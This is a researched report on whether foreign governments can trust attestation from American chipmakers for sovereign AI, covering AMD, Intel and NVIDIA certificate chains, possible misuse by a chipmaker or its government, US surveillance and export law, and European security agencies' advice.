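# Whether states and firms outside the US accept attestation from American chipmakers for sovereign AI

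## What does a foreign buyer trust when it checks an American chip?

AI is sovereign when a state or firm controls its data, operation and continued availability under its own law. Governments that want sovereign AI usually have to run it on processors from American companies, chiefly Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Recent server chips from all three support attestation, in which the chip signs a report identifying its hardware and the firmware and software it is running. A buyer in another country can check that report before sending the chip any data. The buyer can trust the signature because it traces back to a key held by the chipmaker, so a government that relies on the report also relies on the chipmaker.

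Suppose a European health ministry wants to run a language model over patient records but has no suitable data centre, so it rents servers. The ministry can encrypt the records on disk and on the network, but the model has to process them unencrypted. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, can read and change everything in a customer's memory. Cloud operators address this risk with background checks and access audits (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). These are promises about staff, so the ministry still has to trust the operator and anyone in a position to give the operator orders.

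Confidential computing means running a workload so that the processor shields its memory from the machine's operator. The protected area of the processor is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine (VM), which is a complete computer in software with its own operating system. The chip encrypts the VM's memory with a key that it generates and never gives to the hypervisor, and the hardware detects attempts to swap or replay pieces of that memory. The ministry cannot see remotely whether the operator has switched these protections on, so it needs attestation to provide evidence that they are.

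### One check, from measurement to key

Before the VM starts, the ministry builds it, encrypts the disk that holds the model and the records, and withholds the key. It also works out what fingerprint the VM should have at launch.

When the operator launches the VM, the AMD Secure Processor measures it. The Secure Processor is a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, with its own firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware). Measuring here means hashing, which reduces data to a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the data changes. The Secure Processor takes the VM's starting memory one page at a time and folds each page into a running digest:

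new digest = SHA-384 (old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each digest is calculated partly from the one before it, so the final value depends on every hashed byte, its location in memory and the loading order. In a typical launch, the digest covers the VM's firmware, the operating system's kernel, the small startup disk, the startup options and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover anything the VM loads later, so the ministry separately encrypts the disk that holds its model and records, which the VM opens after launch.

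The running VM then requests a report from the Secure Processor. The report is about one kilobyte long and contains the digest, the firmware versions, the security settings, normally the chip's identity, and 64 bytes that the VM can fill with any data. If the ministry has just sent the VM a random number, the VM can return it in those bytes to show that the report is fresh. It can also include a hash of its public key there, to show that the encrypted connection to the ministry ends inside the protected VM. The Secure Processor signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. It derives this key from secrets that AMD fuses into each chip during manufacture, combined with the firmware versions in use, so every chip has a different VCEK, which changes when the firmware version does.

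Next comes the verifier, the software or service that checks the report and decides whether to accept it. It has to establish that the VCEK belongs to a real AMD chip, and for that it needs certificates, signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given holder. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets out the chain:

- The AMD Root Key signs its own certificate and the certificate of an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key.
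- The AMD SEV Key signs the certificate of the individual chip's VCEK.
- The VCEK signs the attestation report.

AMD has a separate root key for most product lines, and its Key Distribution System provides the certificates over the internet. The verifier follows the signatures up to the AMD Root Key. No higher key signs that one, so the verifier can only compare the root certificate with a copy that the ministry installed beforehand. The root key and the hardware beneath it form the root of trust, which every other check depends on but cannot test.

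A certificate chain can be valid even if the key at its end has leaked, so the verifier also checks AMD's revocation list, which names the certificates AMD has withdrawn. It rejects reports from firmware older than a minimum version that the ministry sets, since old firmware may have known vulnerabilities. The certificates, revocation lists and reference values that a verifier needs from the chipmaker are together called collateral.

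So far the verifier has established only that a genuine AMD chip signed the report. It must still compare the digest with the one the ministry expects and confirm that debugging access is off. The comparison works only if the ministry can rebuild its software byte for byte, because even a different timestamp in one file changes the digest. Not every buyer has to do this alone. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software identically, describes users relying on a community that has vetted the measurements.

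*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that releases disk keys only after attestation, on Intel machines whose owners nobody vets. A service called a key broker stores each disk key with the expected measurement of the virtual machine (VM). If the measurement matches, the broker releases the key in a form that only the attested VM can use. If the kernel or the firmware differs, the disk stays locked and the launch stops. The system repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes. Key custody, meaning who physically and legally controls the broker, matters as much to the ministry as the cryptography does.

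### Where Intel and NVIDIA differ

Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). It works on the same principle, but signing a report involves more of Intel's own software. As *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and the survey *SoK* (2025) describe it, the processor first produces an unsigned report for use inside the machine. A quoting enclave, a small Intel-signed program in its own TEE, confirms that the report came from the same machine and signs it with an attestation key. Another Intel-signed enclave certifies the attestation key with a provisioning certification key specific to that platform, which Intel's certificate authority certifies in turn. An AMD report contains one measurement, whereas TDX has five measurement registers. The VM can extend four of them while it runs, so an Intel report can also cover software that loads after launch.

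Verification depends heavily on one particular root key, as *EnclaveX* (2026) showed by accident. Its experiments used pre-production Intel hardware, whose signatures lead to a different root. Intel's verification library could not verify those signatures, so the researchers had to skip verification.

Intel also requires the operator to register each machine with it. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the operator does this at first boot, after adding or swapping a processor, and after some firmware fixes. At a site with no internet connection, the operator can register a machine by carrying a file to a connected computer and bringing back the resulting certificates. Intel stores the platform's root keys on its own servers if the operator registers the machine directly, but discards them after deriving the provisioning key if the operator uses the certificate service. The ministry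 can check which method was used by looking at a flag in the certificate.

The ministry's model will mostly run on a graphics processor (GPU), which cannot do confidential computing alone. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's version needs a protected VM on the main processor, such as one under TDX or SEV. The VM checks the GPU and sends it data over an encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the Blackwell generation also encrypts the connections between GPUs, so prompts, answers and model weights stay protected along the whole path.

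NVIDIA's chain has five certificates. The root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioner that signs device identities, the individual GPU and the key that signs the report. The verifier checks with an NVIDIA server that each certificate is still valid. The GPU then sends its report, which contains 64 records of hashed firmware and settings, and the verifier compares them with reference values that it downloads from NVIDIA.

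The ministry built the VM on the main processor, so it can calculate the VM's expected measurement itself, but it cannot do this for the GPU because the firmware is closed. NVIDIA generates the GPU's reference values when it builds the driver and firmware, then signs them and hosts them for download. NVIDIA therefore supplies both the product being tested and the standard it is tested against. The GPU also depends on a protected VM, so a ministry that runs NVIDIA GPUs alongside AMD or Intel processors depends on two American root keys.

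All of this collateral originates with the chipmakers. A buyer can store much of it locally, but the length of time varies widely. The terms below come from AMD's documentation, Intel's *Cache Management Flows* and *Infrastructure Setup*, and NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

| Collateral | Local storage | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AMD root and intermediate certificates | Yes | 25 years |
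| AMD chip certificate | Yes, even for firmware that AMD has not released yet | 7 years, for one set of firmware versions |
| AMD revocation list | Yes | Until the update date in the list |
| Intel platform certificate | Yes | Long-lived, but firmware fixes can require a new one |
| Intel firmware levels, enclave identities and revocation lists | Yes; for production use Intel makes caching compulsory | 30 days from download |
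| NVIDIA reference values and certificate status | Yes, with Trust Outpost, an on-site cache that requires an agreement with NVIDIA | NVIDIA gives no general term |

AMD's arrangement best suits a buyer who wants little contact with the chipmaker. Intel's verification collateral goes out of date within a month. Each time a ministry uses NVIDIA's online service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity, according to its privacy notice.

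### What a valid report proves

If every check succeeds on an AMD machine, the ministry knows that a genuine AMD chip with known firmware launched a VM from exactly the bytes the ministry expected, and that this VM supplied the 64 bytes in the report. The ministry learns much more from this than from an operator's written assurance.

The buyer cannot tell from the report whether the software is safe. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies the software but does not show how it behaves, so a VM with a back door still has a valid digest. The report also does not cover what happens after launch. If an attacker later breaks into the VM through a flaw in its code, the report does not change. Side channels, such as the timing of the VM's operations, can still leak information to the hypervisor.

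The report may also cover less of the software than the ministry assumes. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of four attestation levels: the physical platform, the firmware, the operating system's kernel, and everything above the kernel. According to the paper, deployed systems in their most basic form mainly cover the first two, and cloud operators do not always expose evidence for the others. A ministry that rents a ready-made confidential VM may therefore still be trusting some of the cloud operator's code.

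Attestation helps the ministry control its data and, in part, what software runs. Sovereign AI, as defined above, also includes continued availability, which the design does not cover. The operator can still refuse to start the VM, deprive it of resources or switch off the power.

### From the operator to the chipmaker

Switzerland's national cyber security centre, the NCSC, writes in *Confidential computing* (2025) that the technology makes the customer less dependent on the trustworthiness of the cloud operator but newly dependent on that of the TEE's vendor. The centre considers this a gain that contributes to digital sovereignty. It judges that an operator and a chipmaker could in theory collude, but would find this extremely difficult to do, let alone keep secret. That seems right if the two companies act on their own initiative, but it may not hold if the chipmaker's own government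 orders it to cooperate, a case the brief does not discuss.

Asad and colleagues write that an SEV-SNP deployment "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". This slightly understates the remaining trust in the operator, because the design assumes that whoever has physical control of the running machine, in most clouds the operator, will not attack the silicon or the memory wiring. Researchers have shown practical attacks of this kind, including BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. AMD's firmware now checks for BadRAM-type attacks at startup and includes the result in the attestation report, but AMD does not promise that SEV-SNP will stop physical attacks in general, so the ministry still needs a data centre whose staff it has some reason to trust.

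The ministry has to trust the chipmaker to sign honestly, to make hardware and firmware that protect the data, and to keep supplying collateral and updates. Each of these can fail separately.

A foreign buyer has to trust the chipmaker to sign certificates only for real chips. The verifier can test whether AMD signed a chip's certificate, but not whether AMD signed it for a real chip, so whoever controls the root key could certify an imitation. According to AMD's specification, the company does not store chip certificates but generates each one on request, including certificates for firmware that the chip has never run. That suggests that AMD holds material from which it can work out every chip's keys, although this is not in the specification. The technical literature mostly sets aside the risk of false certification. Patidar and colleagues, who include Intel staff, exclude a compromise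 of Intel's verification service or of NVIDIA's root signing keys from their threat model. That is reasonable for an engineering paper, but the excluded risk is close to the main concern of a buyer such as a foreign ministry of health.

A foreign buyer trusts the hardware and firmware that protect the data, and flaws in them can let an attacker forge attestation reports even if the chipmaker is honest. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who chained several firmware vulnerabilities on AMD's Milan processors and extracted the secret from which those chips derive their signing keys. An attacker with that secret could forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. AMD patched the initial entry point.

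An equal difficulty with NVIDIA is that outsiders cannot see enough to judge its chips. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, intercepted traffic between the parts of an H100 GPU and read its control registers as a hostile operator would. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, as they should if the barrier works, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most registers do. The team also found that commands to the GPU's control processor are encrypted but most of the surrounding metadata is not, so an operator can follow the activity and perhaps reorder or repeat commands. None of this exposed a customer's data, but the team could not determine whether the path that ordinary GPU programs use leaks anything, because the software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. The tests covered a single H100-generation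 GPU, so they do not show how newer chips behave.

**Continued supply** is the most ordinary of the three dependences. In 2025 Jun Kimura of Datachain noticed that a seven-year Intel certificate was about to expire. Intel uses it to sign the information about firmware levels that every TDX verifier needs. In *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, a post on Intel's public forum, Kimura asked whether a new one would arrive in time, since Datachain's system strictly enforces expiry dates. An Intel moderator replied that the company had issued a replacement that day, and nothing broke. But a customer with a strict verifier could do nothing except ask Intel for a new certificate.

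Shorter interruptions can also block verification. Intel's hosted verifier checks the main processor and by default passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA (Intel, 2026). If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's returns no result at all. A verifier on the buyer's premises avoids this failure but still needs the makers' collateral.

If a chipmaker stopped supplying a country altogether, the ministry's machines would keep running at first, and their memory would stay encrypted because the chips generate the keys themselves. Problems would start at the verifier, and how soon depends on rules that the buyer partly sets. For instance, the software vendor Anjuna describes how its own product works offline in *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*. The product rejects every report once its AMD revocation list is out of date, but an emergency override can suspend revocation checking.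 A ministry could use such an override to keep working, but it would no longer learn which keys AMD has withdrawn.

Firmware updates are harder to do without. Intel aims to publish security fixes for TDX about twice a year. A buyer cut off from them would be running hardware with publicly known vulnerabilities, and a valid report would be weaker evidence of security with each missed fix. The problem would be worse for new Intel machines, because an operator that could not register them with Intel could not get the certificates needed to produce a report that can be verified against Intel's root key.

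## What could an American root of trust be used for against a foreign buyer?

A chipmaker could act against a customer in four ways, on its own initiative or on its government's orders. It could certify a false device as genuine, sign harmful firmware, withhold attestation collateral and updates, or use its online verifier to learn who runs what and where. Either of the first two could expose the buyer's data but would also require access to the buyer's machines or network, while withholding collateral and updates requires only a decision to stop supplying them.

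### What each misuse would take

Suppose an intelligence agency wants the patient records of the European health ministry in the earlier example. The agency could write a program that imitates a protected VM on an AMD chip, and get AMD to certify the program's signing key as if it belonged to a real processor. The program could then send the ministry a report containing the digest the ministry expects, which anyone with the VM's startup files can calculate. The report would pass the checks of the ministry's key broker, which would then release the disk key to a machine whose memory the agency can read.

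To use the false certificate, the agency also has to put the imitation where the ministry expects its server to be and get a copy of the encrypted disk. Both probably require the cloud operator's cooperation or a break-in. The ministry can make this harder by listing the chips it rents and rejecting reports from all others. AMD would then have to certify a second key for a chip on the list, and anyone who compared the two certificates would have evidence of the fraud. If AMD can work out the real chip's private key, it could avoid leaving this evidence.

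The maker could also get the same records through harmful firmware. The chips accept security firmware only if the maker has signed it, and the maker could sign a version that copies out a VM's memory or reports a false measurement. The operator would still have to install it, knowingly or as a routine update. A researcher might find it if the maker sent it to every customer, and if the maker sent it to only one site, that site's copy would differ from everyone else's. The attestation report might not reveal the change. AMD's report identifies firmware by version number, so a harmful build could carry the same number as a legitimate one. NVIDIA's report contains hashes of the firmware, but the verifier compares them with values NVIDIA supplies.

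The chipmaker could withhold collateral without any engineering work or an accomplice, since the buyer's stored copies expire on their own. This could work as pressure because the chipmaker can resume supply at any time, but it wouldn't work for spying because the buyer would notice.

A chipmaker that hosts a verifier learns about the customers who use it. Someone with the logs of NVIDIA's service could estimate how many GPUs a customer has, roughly where they are and when they start work. A digest that matches a known product can also reveal which software the customer runs. The logs contain no patient records. The ministry could avoid most of this exposure by running its own verifier, although a request for an AMD chip certificate still identifies a chip and its firmware. Such records would matter more if the US government required location checks on exported chips.

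### Why the root key does not decrypt a running workload

The root key only signs data, and nobody can derive from it the key a chip uses to encrypt a VM's memory. Someone who stole AMD's root key today could not use it to read records that a genuine chip is already processing. The thief would have to deceive the ministry the next time it releases a disk key, or get malicious firmware onto the chip.

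Firmware is the more dangerous of these because on AMD machines it runs on the Secure Processor, which manages the memory keys. If the operator could load a harmful version without a restart, it might expose a VM that is already running. If a restart is needed, only VMs launched afterward would be at risk.

There appears to be no public evidence that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, or a government acting through them, has misused an attestation root against a customer. The known attacks come from researchers who exploited flaws without the chipmaker's help. China has accused NVIDIA of building security risks into its chips, which NVIDIA denies, but that dispute is about tracking and remote shutdown rather than forged attestation.

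The lack of evidence of such misuse is only weak reassurance, because a well-made false certificate would look like any other and a company under a secret order could not tell its customers. Intelligence agencies have secretly controlled an encryption supplier before, the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG.

### The dispute over management processors

Some researchers think a foreign buyer should worry less about certificates than about a small computer that Intel and AMD build into their platforms. *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control* (Loohuis, 2026), a feature for the technology news site The Register, describes Intel's Management Engine and AMD's Platform Security Processor. Both run below the operating system and the hypervisor, which cannot observe them. AMD's is the Secure Processor that signs attestation reports, whereas Intel's sits in a separate controller and does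 not sign TDX reports.

John Goodacre, a professor of computer architectures who formerly led a British government programme on secure hardware, considers the Management Engine a serious risk. It has its own memory and network software, and it can share the main computer's network address, so a firewall cannot distinguish its traffic from the computer's. He cites PLATINUM, a state-backed hacking group that Microsoft caught in 2017 using an Intel remote-management feature to move stolen data past the victim's firewall. This did not require a flaw in the chip, as long as the feature was on and the hackers had the password, which in documented cases was still the factory default.

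Aurélien Francillon, a security researcher at the French engineering school EURECOM, agrees that the engine could "probably be used as a backdoor, like many other things". He helped build a working backdoor in hard-disk firmware, and three months after he presented it, leaked documents showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) already had one. But he compares a chip backdoor to a back door in a castle, which an attacker can reach only after getting past the walls. If the operator isolates its management network and monitors it, he thinks only "very high-end attacks" would succeed. On servers, he worries more about the baseboard management controller, a separate chip for remote administration. Vincent Strubel, who directs the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that every cloud provider depends on components that Europe does not fully control.

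Loohuis notes that Goodacre and Francillon agree on most of the facts but disagree about how far an operator's defences reduce the risk. Francillon's argument seems strong for attacks by criminals and weaker for attacks by the American state, which has the resources for the attacks he leaves out. Goodacre's evidence comes largely from office laptops, and none of the cases in the article involves the Management Engine reading memory that TDX has encrypted. For a ministry using confidential computing, AMD's security processor is a more direct concern than the Management Engine, because SEV-SNP, AMD's memory protection, depends on it. In April 2026 researchers demonstrated Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that used only software and worked every time.

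### What American law can compel

Buyers mainly worry about three American legal powers. The first is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data held by an American provider, even data stored abroad. It applies to companies that offer communication or remote computing services, and a Congressional Research Service memo quotes the definition of remote computing as providing storage or processing to the public. An American cloud company easily meets that definition, but a chipmaker that has only sold a processor does not, and it has no customer data to hand over.

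A chipmaker's online services might make it a covered provider. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a 2018 ruling that the cruise line Royal Caribbean was a covered provider because it gave passengers internet access, regardless of its main business. A court could perhaps reason the same way about a chipmaker's hosted verifier, but the government would get the verifier's logs, not the ministry's records.

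Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) worries buyers more because it works in secret. It lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each person. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year, and the government then directs "electronic communication service providers" to help. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, a company that disobeys a valid directive faces fines of at least $250,000 a day.

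In 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) widened the definition of a provider. The statute now covers "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or may carry communications (govinfo). The law firm ZwillGen explains that Congress dropped the requirement that the company be a *communication* service provider, so access to equipment is enough. The change followed a 2022 case in which the surveillance court examined an unnamed company service by service and ruled that it was not a provider (ZwillGen, 2023).

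Supporters presented the amendment as a narrow update. Marc Zwillinger, who advised the court in that case, disagrees, and the Brennan Center quotes his warning that the government would apply the "overly broad language" to many other services. The center itself reads the new definition as covering almost any American business. Peter Swire, in a chapter published by the law firm Alston & Bird, argues that the older definition was already broad. The campaign group Restore The Fourth points out that the government has classified which companies Congress had in mind, so outsiders cannot use that information to settle the question.

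Loohuis writes that hardware manufacturers now count as providers, but the statute does not name them. To count, a chipmaker would have to be a service provider with access to the equipment, and selling a processor does not clearly make it a service provider or give it that access. A chipmaker that runs a hosted verifier or manages machines remotely fits the statute's wording better. Even then, it is unclear whether the government could require it to sign a false certificate or harmful firmware. The 2022 case was about who counts as a provider, not what a provider must do.

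Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The government wants Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to do this through the annual defence bill. One Senate bill would narrow the definition of a provider.

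Export controls are the legal power that most clearly applies to a chipmaker. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department has already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Such a letter could plausibly stop shipments of chips and firmware to a country.

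Lawyers disagree about whether the Commerce Department could also stop a foreign customer from using an online service, such as a hosted verifier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the department concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would explicitly give the department power over such use, which suggests it may not have that power yet. Export controls restrict what a company may supply, so they suit an order to withhold collateral much better than an order to deceive a customer.

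### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government showed how quickly it can use export controls in a case that involved AI models, not chips or attestation. On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown explains that Anthropic now needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real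 time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials considered the bypass dangerous, but Anthropic considered it narrow, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities. Lutnick's letter gave the company no specifics. It cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown says it is unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

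Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the controls on Mythos only. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government early access to future models for testing.

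European politicians reacted within hours. French MP Philippe Latombe called the order a "kill switch". European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the order further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Finnish MEP Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

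European governments also tried to regain access to the models. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes negotiations between the EU and the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA concludes that Washington has shown it can use AI access as a lever of foreign policy, without warning or meaningful recourse for allies. The law professor Théodore Christakis disputes that Washington used it that way against Europe. In his opinion article *The Anthropic episode*, he points out that the government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users, including Americans. Export control was the strongest tool immediately available, and it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans. He concludes that this is why the rule was based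 on nationality, and notes that Americans lost the models too.

Christakis is probably right about the motive, though his argument is weaker for the last days of June, when approved American organisations had Mythos again and foreign ones were still waiting. But he accepts that one government's decision was enough to remove the models from everyone, and a buyer who wants continued access has to prepare for that whatever the motive.

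A chip buyer can conclude from this that the Commerce Department can act against an American technology company within a day, that allies may get no exemption, and that the company may comply even if it thinks the order is wrong. The department also has stronger legal authority to control chips and firmware than it had to control access to a model. A chipmaker that cannot tell which country a certificate request comes from might have to cut off more customers than the order names, as Anthropic did.

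The effects would be slower, however, because a chip in a European data centre would keep running while its collateral aged, whereas Anthropic's customers lost the models as soon as the company switched them off. A buyer also can't infer from this case that a chipmaker would forge a certificate or sign harmful firmware, because the department told Anthropic to stop providing a service, and Anthropic announced this the same day.

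## What do European security agencies advise?

The European security agencies that have written about confidential computing recommend turning it on, and they accept that it makes the buyer dependent on the chipmaker. They disagree about how far a buyer can rely on the technology. France's ANSSI tells users not to depend on it if they think the cloud operator may be hostile, while Switzerland's NCSC recommends it for critical applications that need protection from the operator.

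### ANSSI's four attackers

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives the most detailed advice. ANSSI asks users to decide first who might attack them, and describes four possible attackers.

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | ANSSI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same server | Use its own share of the machine, and perhaps exploit a flaw to spy on its neighbours or gain administrator rights | Ordinary VM isolation should be enough; turn on confidential VMs as an extra layer |
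| A malicious administrator, such as a rogue employee | Alter workloads before they start, and read or write their memory while they run | Attest all the software, release keys only after attestation, and harden the workload against the host |
| A physical attacker, such as a malicious cloud company | Read and change memory, tamper with the wiring between components and, with enough skill, extract the chip's secrets | Move to a provider the user trusts, or use the user's own hardware under physical protection |
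| The manufacturer or someone in its supply chain | Copy the private keys stored in the hardware | No specific countermeasure; for highly sensitive data, consider the security of the whole supply chain |

ANSSI's manufacturer category includes "attackers with a very high power to coerce suppliers". This would cover a government that ordered a chipmaker to sign a false certificate or harmful firmware, although ANSSI names no country. Confidential computing assumes that the maker's hardware, firmware and keys are sound, so ANSSI describes supply-chain attackers, including states, as explicitly out of scope. A ministry that fears such an order therefore can't protect itself by configuring the technology better. ANSSI doesn't claim that anyone has compromised Intel or AMD, or estimate how likely that is.

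ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a malicious administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. Its main reasons are that cloud customers can't attest all the software in their VMs and that this software usually isn't built to withstand a hostile host. Yet ANSSI also calls protection against malicious administrators the core purpose of confidential computing, and says no other hardware-based protection is on the market.

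The launch measurement doesn't cover what loads later, so each startup stage has to check the next before running it. According to ANSSI, no current cloud offering of confidential VMs lets customers check every stage. The operator supplies the VM's first firmware, which customers often can't inspect or customise. Startup measurements usually go into a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip, whose code is also closed to customers. Some operators run it outside the protected VM, alongside the hypervisor. The checks also tend to stop once the operating system's kernel has started, before the customer's application loads. An administrator could use any of these gaps to insert altered code.

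Customers who rent a whole physical server without the operator's hypervisor can already close these gaps, but ANSSI warns that the design requires expert engineering.

An ordinary operating system trusts the hardware beneath it, but in a confidential VM the hypervisor imitates much of that hardware, and a hostile host can make it misbehave. ANSSI cites researchers who sent protected VMs unexpected interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event, which changed what the VMs' programs did next. Others ran protected programs one instruction at a time and worked out secrets from the patterns. Software cannot fully prevent some of these leaks. ANSSI concludes that nobody can fully trust the protections, which researchers have regularly got around since they first appeared about ten years ago.

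Many customers also choose services that require them to trust the operator again. If the ministry uses the operator's key management service, the operator can access the keys whatever the chip does, even if the ministry supplied them. ANSSI recommends using a separate key provider or a key service that the user runs. It adds that this creates another possible point of failure, since an outage at either company, or on the link between them, stops the whole system. It also advises customers to treat ready-made "confidential services" with the same caution as the ordinary versions, because the operator runs them and the customer can never meaningfully attest them.

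ANSSI still thinks confidential VMs are a net benefit in most cases. They make it harder for customers sharing a server to spy on each other, and an administrator can no longer simply read the memory. A ministry that followed this advice would add confidential computing, but would also either choose an operator it would trust without it or use dedicated hardware.

### No certificate and no exemption from foreign law

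When ANSSI wrote its paper, none of the AMD, Arm or Intel platforms had been through a Common Criteria evaluation, which could have reduced how much buyers had to trust the chipmaker. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, independent laboratories usually test a product against a protection profile, a published set of requirements for that type of product. No profile existed at the time for secure remote execution, which means running code on someone else's machine and proving through attestation that it runs as intended. ANSSI has certified several TEEs under the scheme, but none of them supported secure remote execution. Buyers therefore had to rely on the makers' documentation and whatever outside researchers found.

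France grants its SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services that meet a strict list of security requirements. Section 19.6 of version 3.2 concerns protection from non-European law, and ANSSI concludes that confidential computing does not meet that section by itself. ANSSI doesn't explain why, but its attacker model suggests a reason. An operator acting under a foreign order has both administrator rights and physical access, and ANSSI does not think the technology can withstand that combination. An American cloud company therefore can't rely on confidential computing alone to resolve French concerns about American law.

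ANSSI wants cloud providers to do much of the work of improving matters. They should:

- open the source code of the VM firmware and the virtual TPM, and have the chip measure the firmware
- extend the measurements through the kernel and its startup options to the files that the customer's applications run from
- let customers customise these components, or at least rebuild them and get an identical result
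- supply tools for building and maintaining confidential workloads, and adopt common protocols for attestation and key release
- promote independent security evaluation

Nearly all of this would reduce how much a customer has to trust the operator. The customer would learn more about the chipmaker only from the evaluation, and even a good result would not show what firmware the company might later sign under orders.

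### Why the Swiss agency is more positive

Switzerland's NCSC described the same dependence on the TEE's vendor five months before ANSSI did, but reached a more favourable conclusion. It sees no technical security reason to avoid confidential computing, and recommends it for security-critical applications wherever possible and economically feasible. Its examples are key management, sensitive data and the messaging service Signal, which uses a TEE to match users' contacts. The NCSC expects fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them, to be a better solution in the long run, but current methods are too slow for general use.

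The two agencies have different attackers in mind. The NCSC is mainly concerned with an operator that wants to see its customers' data but lacks the means. To defeat the TEE, this operator would have to collude with the chipmaker, which the NCSC considers very difficult. The NCSC also stresses side-channel attacks, though it regards many of them as still theoretical. ANSSI considers an operator that attacks the chip itself, which takes no help from the supplier, and also someone who can force the supplier to cooperate. The difficulty of collusion doesn't protect against either attacker. It also doesn't protect users of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, one of the NCSC's examples, because Amazon both designed the Nitro system and runs the cloud, so it wouldn't need to collude with another company.

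The NCSC and ANSSI also start from different comparisons, so they can both be right. The NCSC compares confidential computing with an ordinary cloud service, where the customer has only the operator's assurances and some certificates. ANSSI assesses the marketing claim that a remote workload can be as safe as one on the customer's own machines, and finds that it is generally less safe.

The agencies also drew on different evidence, which probably explains some of the difference in tone. The NCSC refers readers to surveys of attacks from 2020 and 2023. ANSSI cites work from 2024 and 2025, including the BadRAM memory attack and several attacks on confidential VMs. The Swiss NCSC is more guarded in its general guidance page, *Cloud computing and cybersecurity*, where it writes that protecting data during processing "remains a challenge, particularly in the context of confidential computing".

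ANSSI's and the NCSC's advice would both lead a ministry that has already chosen its cloud to much the same decision, to turn the protection on. Their advice differs for a ministry that hopes the technology will make an otherwise unacceptable American operator acceptable. ANSSI's is the better guide in that case, because the ministry is worried about a deliberate state-backed attack, which the NCSC hardly considers. The NCSC's advice is sound for more common risks, such as a careless administrator or a criminal who has broken into the hypervisor.

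### Germany plans for continued dependence

Germany's data protection authorities take a position close to ANSSI's. In *Confidential Cloud Computing*, a resolution of June 2025, the conference of federal and state authorities (DSK) recommends confidential computing as an additional layer of defence. It also tells users to assume that a cloud operator can access their data, and rejects as untenable the claim that control over processing passes entirely to the customer.

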